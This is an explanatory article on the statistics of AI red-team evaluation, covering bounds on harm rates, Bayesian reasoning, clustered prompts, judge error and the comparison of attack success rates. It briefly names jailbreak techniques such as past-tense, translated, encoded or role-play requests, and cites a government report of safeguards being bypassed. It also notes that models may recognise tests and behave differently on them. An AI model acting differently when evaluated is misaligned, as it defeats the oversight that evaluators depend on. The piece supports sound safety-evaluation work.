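# Drawing safety conclusions from red-team data when many hypotheses fit the results

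## What a red-team result shows and what it leaves open

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses before users or criminals do. Testers might ask a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon, then recast the request as fiction, translate it, or spread it over a long conversation. Developers red-team a model before they release it and cite the results as evidence about its safety. Drawing a safety conclusion from those results is difficult because testers can try only a finite number of inputs. The results can therefore fit many accounts of how the model behaves, including some in which it is safe and others in which it is dangerous.

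The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to American war games, in which "red teams" played the enemy against "blue teams". Cybersecurity borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network. In AI the term is used more loosely. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. That definition covers both experts who probe a model by hand and programs that send thousands of prompts and score the replies automatically. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, automated red-teaming overlaps with safety benchmarking, where testers run a set list of prompts. The reasoning that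 follows requires an exercise made up of attempts that someone can count and score by one rule, because its calculations use those scores.

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Red-team results often inform both, so someone has to infer how the model will behave in use from how it responded to the attacks.

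### Failures and clean results

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests in which common AI platforms produced viable attack plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how the investigators got past the safeguards of four major platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A single viable plan is enough to show that a platform can produce one, provided that the testers scored it correctly.

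A set of trials with no harmful output cannot prove that a model never produces one, because the testers have tried only some of the possible inputs. CSET likewise says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so its results are a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists red teaming as an effective way to find vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs, and what a team finds also depends on its makeup, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

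When testers find no successful attack, their result is more useful if they also publish its limits. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke two of the models. The other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack it tried. It found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many harmful requests) for them below an estimated $14,000, but this finding doesn't cover attackers with larger budgets.

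Clean results still have value despite these limits, and a failure has limits of its own. It proves that harm is possible but does little to establish the harm rate, which is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution of inputs and scored by a stated rule, yields a harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares harm rates of 1 percent and half a percent, using a test of 520 prompts. Testers should expect about five harmful outputs at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. A single harmful output therefore favours the lower rate, and a clean result favours it more strongly. A clean result can thus be good evidence about how often a model produces harmful outputs, but its strength depends on which hypotheses about the model the evaluator is comparing.

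### Three accounts of one clean result

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a new AI assistant is fit for release, which requires a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 on the misuse requests it receives in use. She specifies a distribution of misuse requests by choosing which topics, languages and styles to include and the share of each. She draws 3,000 requests from it independently and sends each one in a fresh conversation. Each request and its reply count as one trial. A fixed rule scores every reply as harmful or harmless, and all 3,000 are harmless.

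A hypothesis here is a full account of how the model behaves on both tested and untested inputs. At least three hypotheses fit the evaluator's result.

The most reassuring hypothesis is that the model is never harmful, whatever anyone asks it. Engineers who assess simple safety devices take the equivalent idea seriously. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works through the case of a nuclear reactor protection system so simple that an assessor is 70 percent confident it contains no faults. That kind of confidence is much harder to justify for a large language model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to the same query and found that many queries have a small but non-zero chance of drawing out the unwanted behaviour, so even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses can occasionally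 produce usable instructions.

In the second account, the model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 trials. A run of 3,000 trials would then contain 0.3 harmful replies on average, and about three runs in four would be clean. This rate is a tenth of what the requirement allows, but a million misuse requests would still produce about 100 harmful replies. Jones and colleagues stress that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

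In the third account, the model is harmless on everything the evaluator tested but harmful on a kind of input her tests missed. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model that has learned to refuse particular wordings by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role play. Suppose the evaluator left encoded requests out of her distribution, 1 in 100 misuse requests arrives encoded once the model is in use, and the model complies with all of them. The harm rate in use is then at least 1 in 100, ten times the limit, yet her 3,000 trials would have had the same results. The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently on them, because the missed kind of input is then any request that does not look like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations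 and behave differently on them than they would in deployment.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits several theories without settling which is true. The hypotheses that survive the results form the *consistent set*. Deciding which belong takes some judgment, because a clean result strictly rules out very little. A model that is harmful in one trial out of ten could in principle get through 3,000 trials by luck, though this is extraordinarily unlikely. The evaluator therefore needs a stated standard for dropping hypotheses. One common standard drops any hypothesis under which a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This narrowly excludes the hypothesis that the model is harmful once in 1,000 trials on Kaur's test distribution, since she puts the number of clean trials needed at 2,995. The three accounts above all remain in the set.

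Two hypotheses still fit the results, for different reasons. The hypothesis that the model is harmful once in 10,000 trials still fits because the test was small. If it were true, the chance of 30,000 clean trials would be just under 5 percent, below the threshold used here. The other hypothesis is that the model is harmful only on a kind of input the test missed. More trials from the same distribution can't distinguish this from the hypothesis that the model is never harmful, because both give every possible result of those trials the same probability.

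### Weighing the accounts with Bayes' rule

Being in the consistent set does not make a hypothesis likely. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a result should shift belief between hypotheses. It starts from a *prior*, the probability that the evaluator gives a hypothesis before she sees the results. The *likelihood* is the probability of the actual results if that hypothesis were true. Combining the two gives the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once she has taken the results into account. For two hypotheses the rule is short when written in odds:

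posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other.

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that a model is harmful once in 1,000 trials, which just fails the requirement, and that it is never harmful. The evaluator then runs 3,000 trials and sees no harmful replies. A model that is never harmful is certain to produce this result, so the likelihood is 1. A model that is harmful once in 1,000 trials has a 0.999 chance of a harmless reply in each trial, so the likelihood is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, about 1 to 20. The evaluator's probability that the model is harmful once in 1,000 trials has fallen from 50 percent to just under 5 percent.

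Her conclusion still depends on her prior. If she had started out 90 percent sure that the model was the harmful one, the same 3,000 trials would have lowered her confidence only to about 31 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for the other accounts, each time starting from even odds against a model that is never harmful.

| Account of the model | Chance of a clean result in 3,000 trials | Probability of the account before → after | Meets the requirement? |
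|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful once in 1,000 trials | 5% | 50% → 5% | No, just fails |
| Harmful once in 10,000 trials | 74% | 50% → 43% | Yes |
| Harmful only on a kind of input that the tests missed | 100% | 50% → 50% | Depends on how common that input is in use |

The test provides good evidence against the first of these and barely changes the probability of the second, which matters little here because a model of that kind is acceptable. The bottom row is the problem, because 3,000 clean trials give the evaluator no reason to change the probability she assigned to a dangerous gap in her tests relative to a harmless model. To lower it, she needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model or tests on a different distribution.

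### The precedent of nuclear protection software

Software reliability engineers faced this problem decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. A protection system must act when the plant enters a potentially unsafe state, so engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the counterpart of a harm rate. The original target was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported only 1 in 1,000, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case found that this was enough.

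They reached that view by judgment. The software had 100,000 lines of code, and the evidence included an analysis of the code, the record of how the developers had produced it, and intensive testing. But the tests were not statistically representative of the demands the system would meet in operation, so nobody could calculate its reliability directly from them. Littlewood reports that it takes about 4,600 representative test demands without a failure to have 99 percent confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to have the same confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software after the regulator had licensed it.

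Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already explained why testing alone can justify only limited confidence in a system. Final confidence depends on the observer's prior belief and the likelihood of what the observer saw, and a feasible amount of testing adds little when the required reliability is very high. An observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who knew nothing else about the model in the example would give about even odds that the next 3,000 trials would all be clean too. To be much more confident than that, she needs a stronger prior belief, which Littlewood and Strigini insist must have a scientific foundation.

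Later work examined the assumptions behind such calculations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that treating test results as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to pass extensive testing even when its true probability of failure is undesirably large. AI evaluators face these problems too, and they also have more trouble simulating real use. Engineers can simulate the demands on a reactor protection system fairly accurately, but some chatbot users are looking for whatever the testers overlooked.

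### Three ways to reason over what remains

The evaluator can use three families of method to draw a conclusion from her 3,000 clean trials. The first is to take the worst case over plausible hypotheses, without assigning them probabilities. She judges the model by the most dangerous hypothesis still consistent with the results, and the requirement stays unproven until she has an independent reason to rule out the missed kind of input. The second is to work with a set of probabilities because she cannot name a single prior for that hypothesis. She might say only that its probability lies between 1 and 20 percent, carry the whole range through the calculation, and report the lowest and highest probability that the model meets the requirement. The third is robust Bayesian analysis, in which she usually begins with one prior and one posterior, then varies the prior over a stated class to see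 how far the conclusion moves. In a cautious form of this method, conservative Bayesian inference, which developed around safety-critical software, she reports the least favourable conclusion that any prior in the class allows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), for instance, calculates the worst-case probability that a program will keep running without failure. The evaluator can report her conclusion as it stands if it holds under every prior that her colleagues would defend. Otherwise, her report has to name the belief about untested inputs on which the conclusion depends.

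## Writing the claim and counting the trials

The sentence "no harmful outputs were observed" describes a test. It makes no prediction about how the model will behave in use, so no later evidence could prove it wrong. A testable claim names a quantity, such as a harm rate, and sets a limit for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes the *estimand*, the quantity testers want to know, from the *estimate*, the number they compute from the attacks they ran. To define the estimand, testers must specify what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

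Kaur adds that a harm rate depends on how the model was attacked, sampled and scored, as well as on the model itself. A release decision also depends on which version the developer will ship, how long the claim should hold and what rate is tolerable. The evaluator in the running example might fill in the parts like this.

| Part of the claim | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Model version | The release candidate, with its system prompt, sampling settings and filters fixed |
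| Harm category | Practical help with any offence on a published list |
| Threat model | Members of the public with ordinary accounts, who send one message and do not retry |
| Input distribution | Misuse requests in a stated mix of topics, languages and styles |
| Scoring rule | A dated guideline: a reply is harmful if it contains a step that a novice could act on |
| Period | Six months from release, or until the developer changes the model |
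| Tolerated rate | Fewer than 1 harmful reply in 1,000 requests |

She then claims that for six months after release, or until the developer changes the model, fewer than 1 in 1,000 single-message misuse requests from the public will draw a reply that is harmful under the dated guideline. Someone could disprove this by sampling misuse requests after release and scoring the replies. Readers can also see what the claim doesn't cover, such as users who keep trying.

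The harm category and the scoring rule need particular care. In an earlier jailbreak study, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts they treated as requests for political activities that OpenAI prohibits. The Microsoft team reviewed ten prompts from this category and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, often because the prompt asked only whether the model *could* do something. OpenAI has also revised its policy several times since, so a scoring rule that refers to "the usage policy" needs to give the policy's date.

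Current disclosures can be rewritten in the same way. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 "responded safely to every harmful request" in a test of election integrity. The test used 300 harmful single-message requests based on patterns in real use. A testable version might state that fewer than 1 in 100 such requests will draw an unsafe reply, and name the scoring rule and the period covered. According to Kaur, supporting that rate at the usual 95 percent standard requires 299 independent trials without an unsafe reply, so the test is just large enough.

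### What counts as one trial

When testers work through a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can be a trial. If an expert instead probes a model by hand, sending a hundred prompts and basing each one on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. For a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her calculations in their own favour by counting the prompts inside a campaign as separate trials.

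One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, a team's campaigns succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable if the model is acceptable, so it shifts the odds by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. But if the campaigns also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a reference model they know is unsafe, and Kaur expects the rate for acceptable models to be even harder to estimate.

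Retries change the quantity too. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds at the evaluator's limit of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, also measure the chance of success over several attempts. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 7.1 percent, which would mean about 0.5 percent per attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance. But the 15-attempt rate was 0.2 percent for coding and 24.4 percent for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, so no single per-attempt rate describes both.

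Kaur's reading of the 2023 model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, shows how easily readers can confuse the rate of harm per prompt with the rate per response. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 scored responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, but Kaur concludes that nobody can recover it from the card.

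If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, the attack in one of the four cases disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses. A prompt that works once is therefore likely to work again, so five responses to the same prompt give less information than one response to each of five different prompts.

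### Prompts that come in families

The same problem arises when testers build many prompts from one template. The evaluator drew her 3,000 requests independently. Suppose instead that she had written 300 requests and had a program reword each into ten versions. If the model refuses nine versions of a request, it will probably refuse the tenth, so she would learn less from the tenth than from a new request.

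Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which Kish defined for samples that contain groups of similar people:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. The correlation is 0 if results in a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if they are always the same. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample is 3,000 divided by 1.9, or about 1,580. After a clean result, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials. The bound therefore rises from 0.10 percent to 0.19 percent, and the evaluator can no longer claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

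A correlation of 1 would leave her with 300 trials, because a perfectly correlated cluster acts as a single observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). The effective sample can shrink much more when testers sample many replies to the same prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misaligned behaviour in language models, reports that treating every reply as independent would have inflated the effective sample for one measurement more than a hundredfold.

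Repeating the same prompts soon stops helping. In one prompt injection test, Anthropic ran 54 coding and computer scenarios 200 times each against an automated attacker, for a total of 10,800 attempts. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5. If the correlation between attempts within a scenario were 0.1, the 10,800 attempts would give about as much information as 520 independent ones, and more repeats could never raise that number above 540. The result is strong evidence about those 54 scenarios but weaker evidence about new ones.

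An evaluator should decide which prompts count as one family before she looks at the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the right clusters depend on how researchers drew the sample, not just on whether results correlate. For the evaluator, this means grouping prompts by the request or template she made them from. The standard corrections tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50. If nobody recorded the templates, she can group prompts by similarity of meaning, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. On the benchmarks that paper examines, treating every prompt as independent consistently overstated the effective sample size.

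The design effect is only a rule of thumb for a clean result, because Kish's formula describes how clustering increases the variance of an average, while the evaluator's bound depends on the probability of seeing no harm at all. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for model evaluations, don't solve the problem. Testers calculate them from the variation in the results, and 3,000 harmless replies have no variation, so the standard error is zero. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out the same flaw in ordinary error bars, which shrink to zero when a model gets every question right.

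A beta-binomial model represents the families directly by giving each one its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the rates between 0 and 1. The mean of the curve is the overall harm rate, *p*, and its spread determines the correlation. For small *p* and a correlation of 0.1, the chance that a family of ten contains a harmful reply is about 7*p*, compared with 10*p* for ten independent prompts. Each family therefore counts as about seven independent prompts, and 300 clean families put the upper bound at 0.14 percent. This is lower than the 0.19 percent from the design effect but still exceeds the evaluator's limit. Other curve shapes with the same mean and correlation change the bound somewhat, but none raises it above about 0.15 percent.

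Both methods need a value for the correlation, which the evaluator can't estimate from a test with no failures because the results don't vary. The evaluator has to take the value from earlier tests in which a similar model sometimes failed, or assume a cautious one. Bowyer and colleagues put a prior on the correlation and average over its possible values. In their simulations with clustered questions, this was the only method tested whose intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured this method because they generated the data from the same kind of model.

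### Errors in scoring

All of these calculations assume that every score is correct. With thousands of replies, testers usually leave the scoring to an automated judge, often another language model. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The rate at which it flags replies is

flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

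An evaluator who knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly could solve this for the harm rate. Usually she knows only limits for them, and then even unlimited trials would narrow the harm rate to an interval and not to a single value. Economists call this *partial identification*. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without some outside check on the judge the interval runs from 0 to 1, because a judge whose flags had nothing to do with harm could produce any flagged rate. If the sensitivity is at least *a* and the specificity at least *b*, the interval becomes

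(flagged rate + b − 1) / b ≤ harm rate ≤ flagged rate / a

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 responses of which experts had labelled 65 percent toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent of them, with a sensitivity of 79.5 percent and a specificity of 87.1 percent, which gives an interval from 49.7 to 70.7 percent. Allowing for error in the measurement of GPT-4's accuracy widens it to between 46.8 and 74.4 percent.

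Suppose the evaluator's judge misses 5 to 30 percent of harmful replies, so its sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.95. It flags 12 of 3,000 replies, or 0.4 percent, and human reviewers confirm that all 12 are harmful. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate is between 0.4 / 0.95 = 0.42 percent and 0.4 / 0.70 = 0.57 percent. If nobody reviews the flagged replies, and the evaluator knows only that the judge wrongly flags at most 0.2 percent of harmless replies, the lower end falls to 0.21 percent.

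The same correction applies when the judge flags nothing. A clean result in 3,000 independent trials puts the flagged rate below about 0.10 percent, so the harm rate could be as high as 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14 percent. With this judge, the evaluator would need about 4,280 clean trials to claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. If her prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between flags, the design effect would raise the 0.14 percent bound to about 0.27 percent.

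Some judges are far worse than this one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority view of human labellers on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4 percent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The other three, all general-purpose language models, made fewer false alarms but caught only 65, 17 and 6 percent of the harmful replies. If the weakest of them flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, the true harm rate could still be 1.7 percent. All three were small models. Larger ones may do better, but an evaluator would have to check.

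Evaluators usually check a judge by having people label a sample of replies. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set. They then test the share of replies the judge flags in a much larger set against a threshold that allows for those errors and the uncertainty in estimating them. One of their demonstrations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25 percent. The judge's sensitivity is harder to estimate when harms are rare. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 100 replies has a 90 percent chance of containing no harmful ones, and such a sample can't be used to estimate sensitivity. The evaluator would have to collect harmful replies elsewhere, perhaps from a less guarded model, and assume that the judge detects them as well as it detects the tested model's.

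### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often try to show that a new model is safer than the last one, usually by comparing attack success rates, the share of attacks that the judge scored as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for this comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The Microsoft team draws an analogy with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

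Published comparisons sometimes mix quantities in this way. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their method, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31 percent for a rival that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt. Their method drew 392 responses to each prompt and kept the most promising, while the rival drew only one. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once. When the Microsoft team repeated the experiment, single tries succeeded about 20 percent of the time under almost all settings. The team also sent unmodified harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge.

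A comparison between two models can mislead even when the same judge scores both. In the Microsoft team's example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it would be expected to report success rates of 46 and 60 percent. Real judges can even rank the same models in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a rule-based judge scored their attack as successful 24 percent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent. Retries make the problem worse because each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

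An evaluator who wants to compare her assistant with its predecessor should therefore send both the same requests, allow the same number of attempts, and have people check the judge's verdicts on replies from each model. She will also need far more trials than the 299 without a failure that rule out a rate of 1 percent for a single model. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 percent to half a percent takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and even then the test would miss the improvement one time in five.

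## What a clean result is worth when tests resemble use

The evaluator drew her 3,000 requests from a distribution she specified herself. Suppose it matches the *deployment distribution*, the mix of inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose also that the trials are independent and every score is correct. Then only chance can mislead her. A model that occasionally gives harmful replies may happen not to have given one in these 3,000 trials.

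### The zero-failure bound

If the harm rate is *p*, each trial has a 1 − *p* chance of being harmless, and the chance that *n* independent trials are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The evaluator wants the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent, because by the usual standard she can then rule out that rate and every higher one. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

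upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0998 percent, which only just meets her requirement of less than 1 in 1,000.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *n* is large the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular injury can rule out only injury rates above about 3 percent.

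The zero-failure bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method that works for any number of failures. If one of the evaluator's 3,000 replies had been harmful, her upper bound would have been 0.158 percent, and she would have needed about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failure, to get under her limit. She also has to say whether her bound is one-sided. Many statistical programs report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. For a clean result, the upper end is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.123 percent for 3,000 trials, which is above her limit. A one-sided bound is reasonable because she only needs to know that the rate isn't too high, but she should choose it before she sees the results.

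The bound's 95 percent confidence level describes the method, not the probability that this model's harm rate is below 0.0998 percent. If evaluators applied the formula to many models, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5 percent of cases. A probability for this particular model requires a prior. An evaluator who initially considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would now be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.0998 percent. But that prior would have made her 99.9 percent sure before testing that the model fails the requirement, an odd belief to hold about a model trained to refuse.

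Upper bounds can also cause trouble in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95 percent bound chosen for caution may backfire in predictions and decisions, and recommends using the whole posterior distribution. Suppose one assistant has 300 clean trials and another has 3,000, which gives upper bounds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent on their failure rates. A developer who treated these bounds as estimates would conclude that the second assistant is ten times safer, when the only known difference is the size of the test.

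### The cost of ruling out rare harms

Because the bound is roughly 3/*n*, making it ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. The evaluator's 3,000 trials are just enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so she would need about 3 million to rule out 1 in a million. Even that may not be enough for a widely used model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get compliance with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

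This argument is much older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made it about software in civil aircraft, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The number sounds absurdly strict, but it still implies about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The even odds that they give an observer with no prior knowledge, that a program will run as long again as it already has, come from a general formula. After *t*₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the program will run for another *t* hours is

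t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer with no prior knowledge of a system's failure rate would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years, before giving even odds that the next billion hours will also be free of failure. Similarly, after 3,000 clean trials, an evaluator with no prior knowledge would assign only a 0.3 percent probability to the next million all being clean.

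Prior knowledge helps, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours and has been tested for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, an observer who gives even odds after the test must have put the probability at 46 percent before it, so the test added only four percentage points.

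The problem gets worse when a test finds failures. Developers usually respond to a successful attack by retraining the model or adding a filter, and then test again. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability required more testing than the last. Frequent faults tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so if the developer changes the assistant, the evaluator can't simply add her earlier clean trials to the new ones.

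Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more testing. They point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of recognising a failure can be trusted. An AI evaluator who runs 3 million automated trials has the same problem. If her judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, people will have to review about 300 false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who cite their earlier paper for a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

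### How far a clean result moves the odds

An upper bound tells the evaluator which harm rates she can rule out. It doesn't tell her how strongly the result favours one remaining rate over another, which is what she needs to know if, for example, the developer says that a new version halves the harm rate. For this, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio. Call the higher rate *p*₁ and the lower rate *p*₀. A clean result in *n* independent trials has probability (1 − p₁)^n under the higher rate and (1 − p₀)^n under the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives

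likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

In the running example, *p*₁ is 0.1 percent and *p*₀ is 0.05 percent. A clean result in 3,000 trials has about a 5 percent chance under the higher rate and a 22 percent chance under the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.22, so the result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. An evaluator who began with even odds would then be 82 percent sure of the lower rate.

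The same 3,000 trials thus rule out a rate of 0.1 percent at the 95 percent standard but provide only modest evidence that the rate is 0.05 percent instead, because a clean result would be somewhat surprising under either rate. The evidence was much stronger in the earlier comparison with a model that is never harmful, where the factor was about 20.

Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, for a given testing budget. She defines it separately for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can double the odds in favour of the lower of two harm rates, one half the other, only if the higher rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger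 benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular category of harm is this rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured. Doubling the odds is also a low standard, and the factor an evaluator should require depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model.

Reanalysing the same scores can't raise the ceiling. A stricter scoring rule might, because it would count more replies as harmful and so raise the harm rate, but the evaluator would then be measuring a different rate. The calculation also assumes independent trials. Kaur thinks the most important open question about her results is how well adaptive attacks, which learn from earlier replies, can find rare harms.

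### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose that exactly one of the 3,000 replies had been harmful. The likelihood ratio for one failure is

(p₁ / p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^(n − 1)

The first part raises the odds of the higher rate because a failure is more likely at that rate, and the second lowers them because the other 2,999 replies were harmless. The table shows which part has the larger effect as harm becomes rarer, always comparing a rate with half that rate. The last column uses Kaur's figures.

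| Harm rates compared | Effect of 3,000 clean trials | Effect of one failure in 3,000 trials | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 3.7 million times towards the lower rate | 1.8 million times towards the lower rate | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 times towards the lower rate | 2.2 times towards the lower rate | 4,602 |
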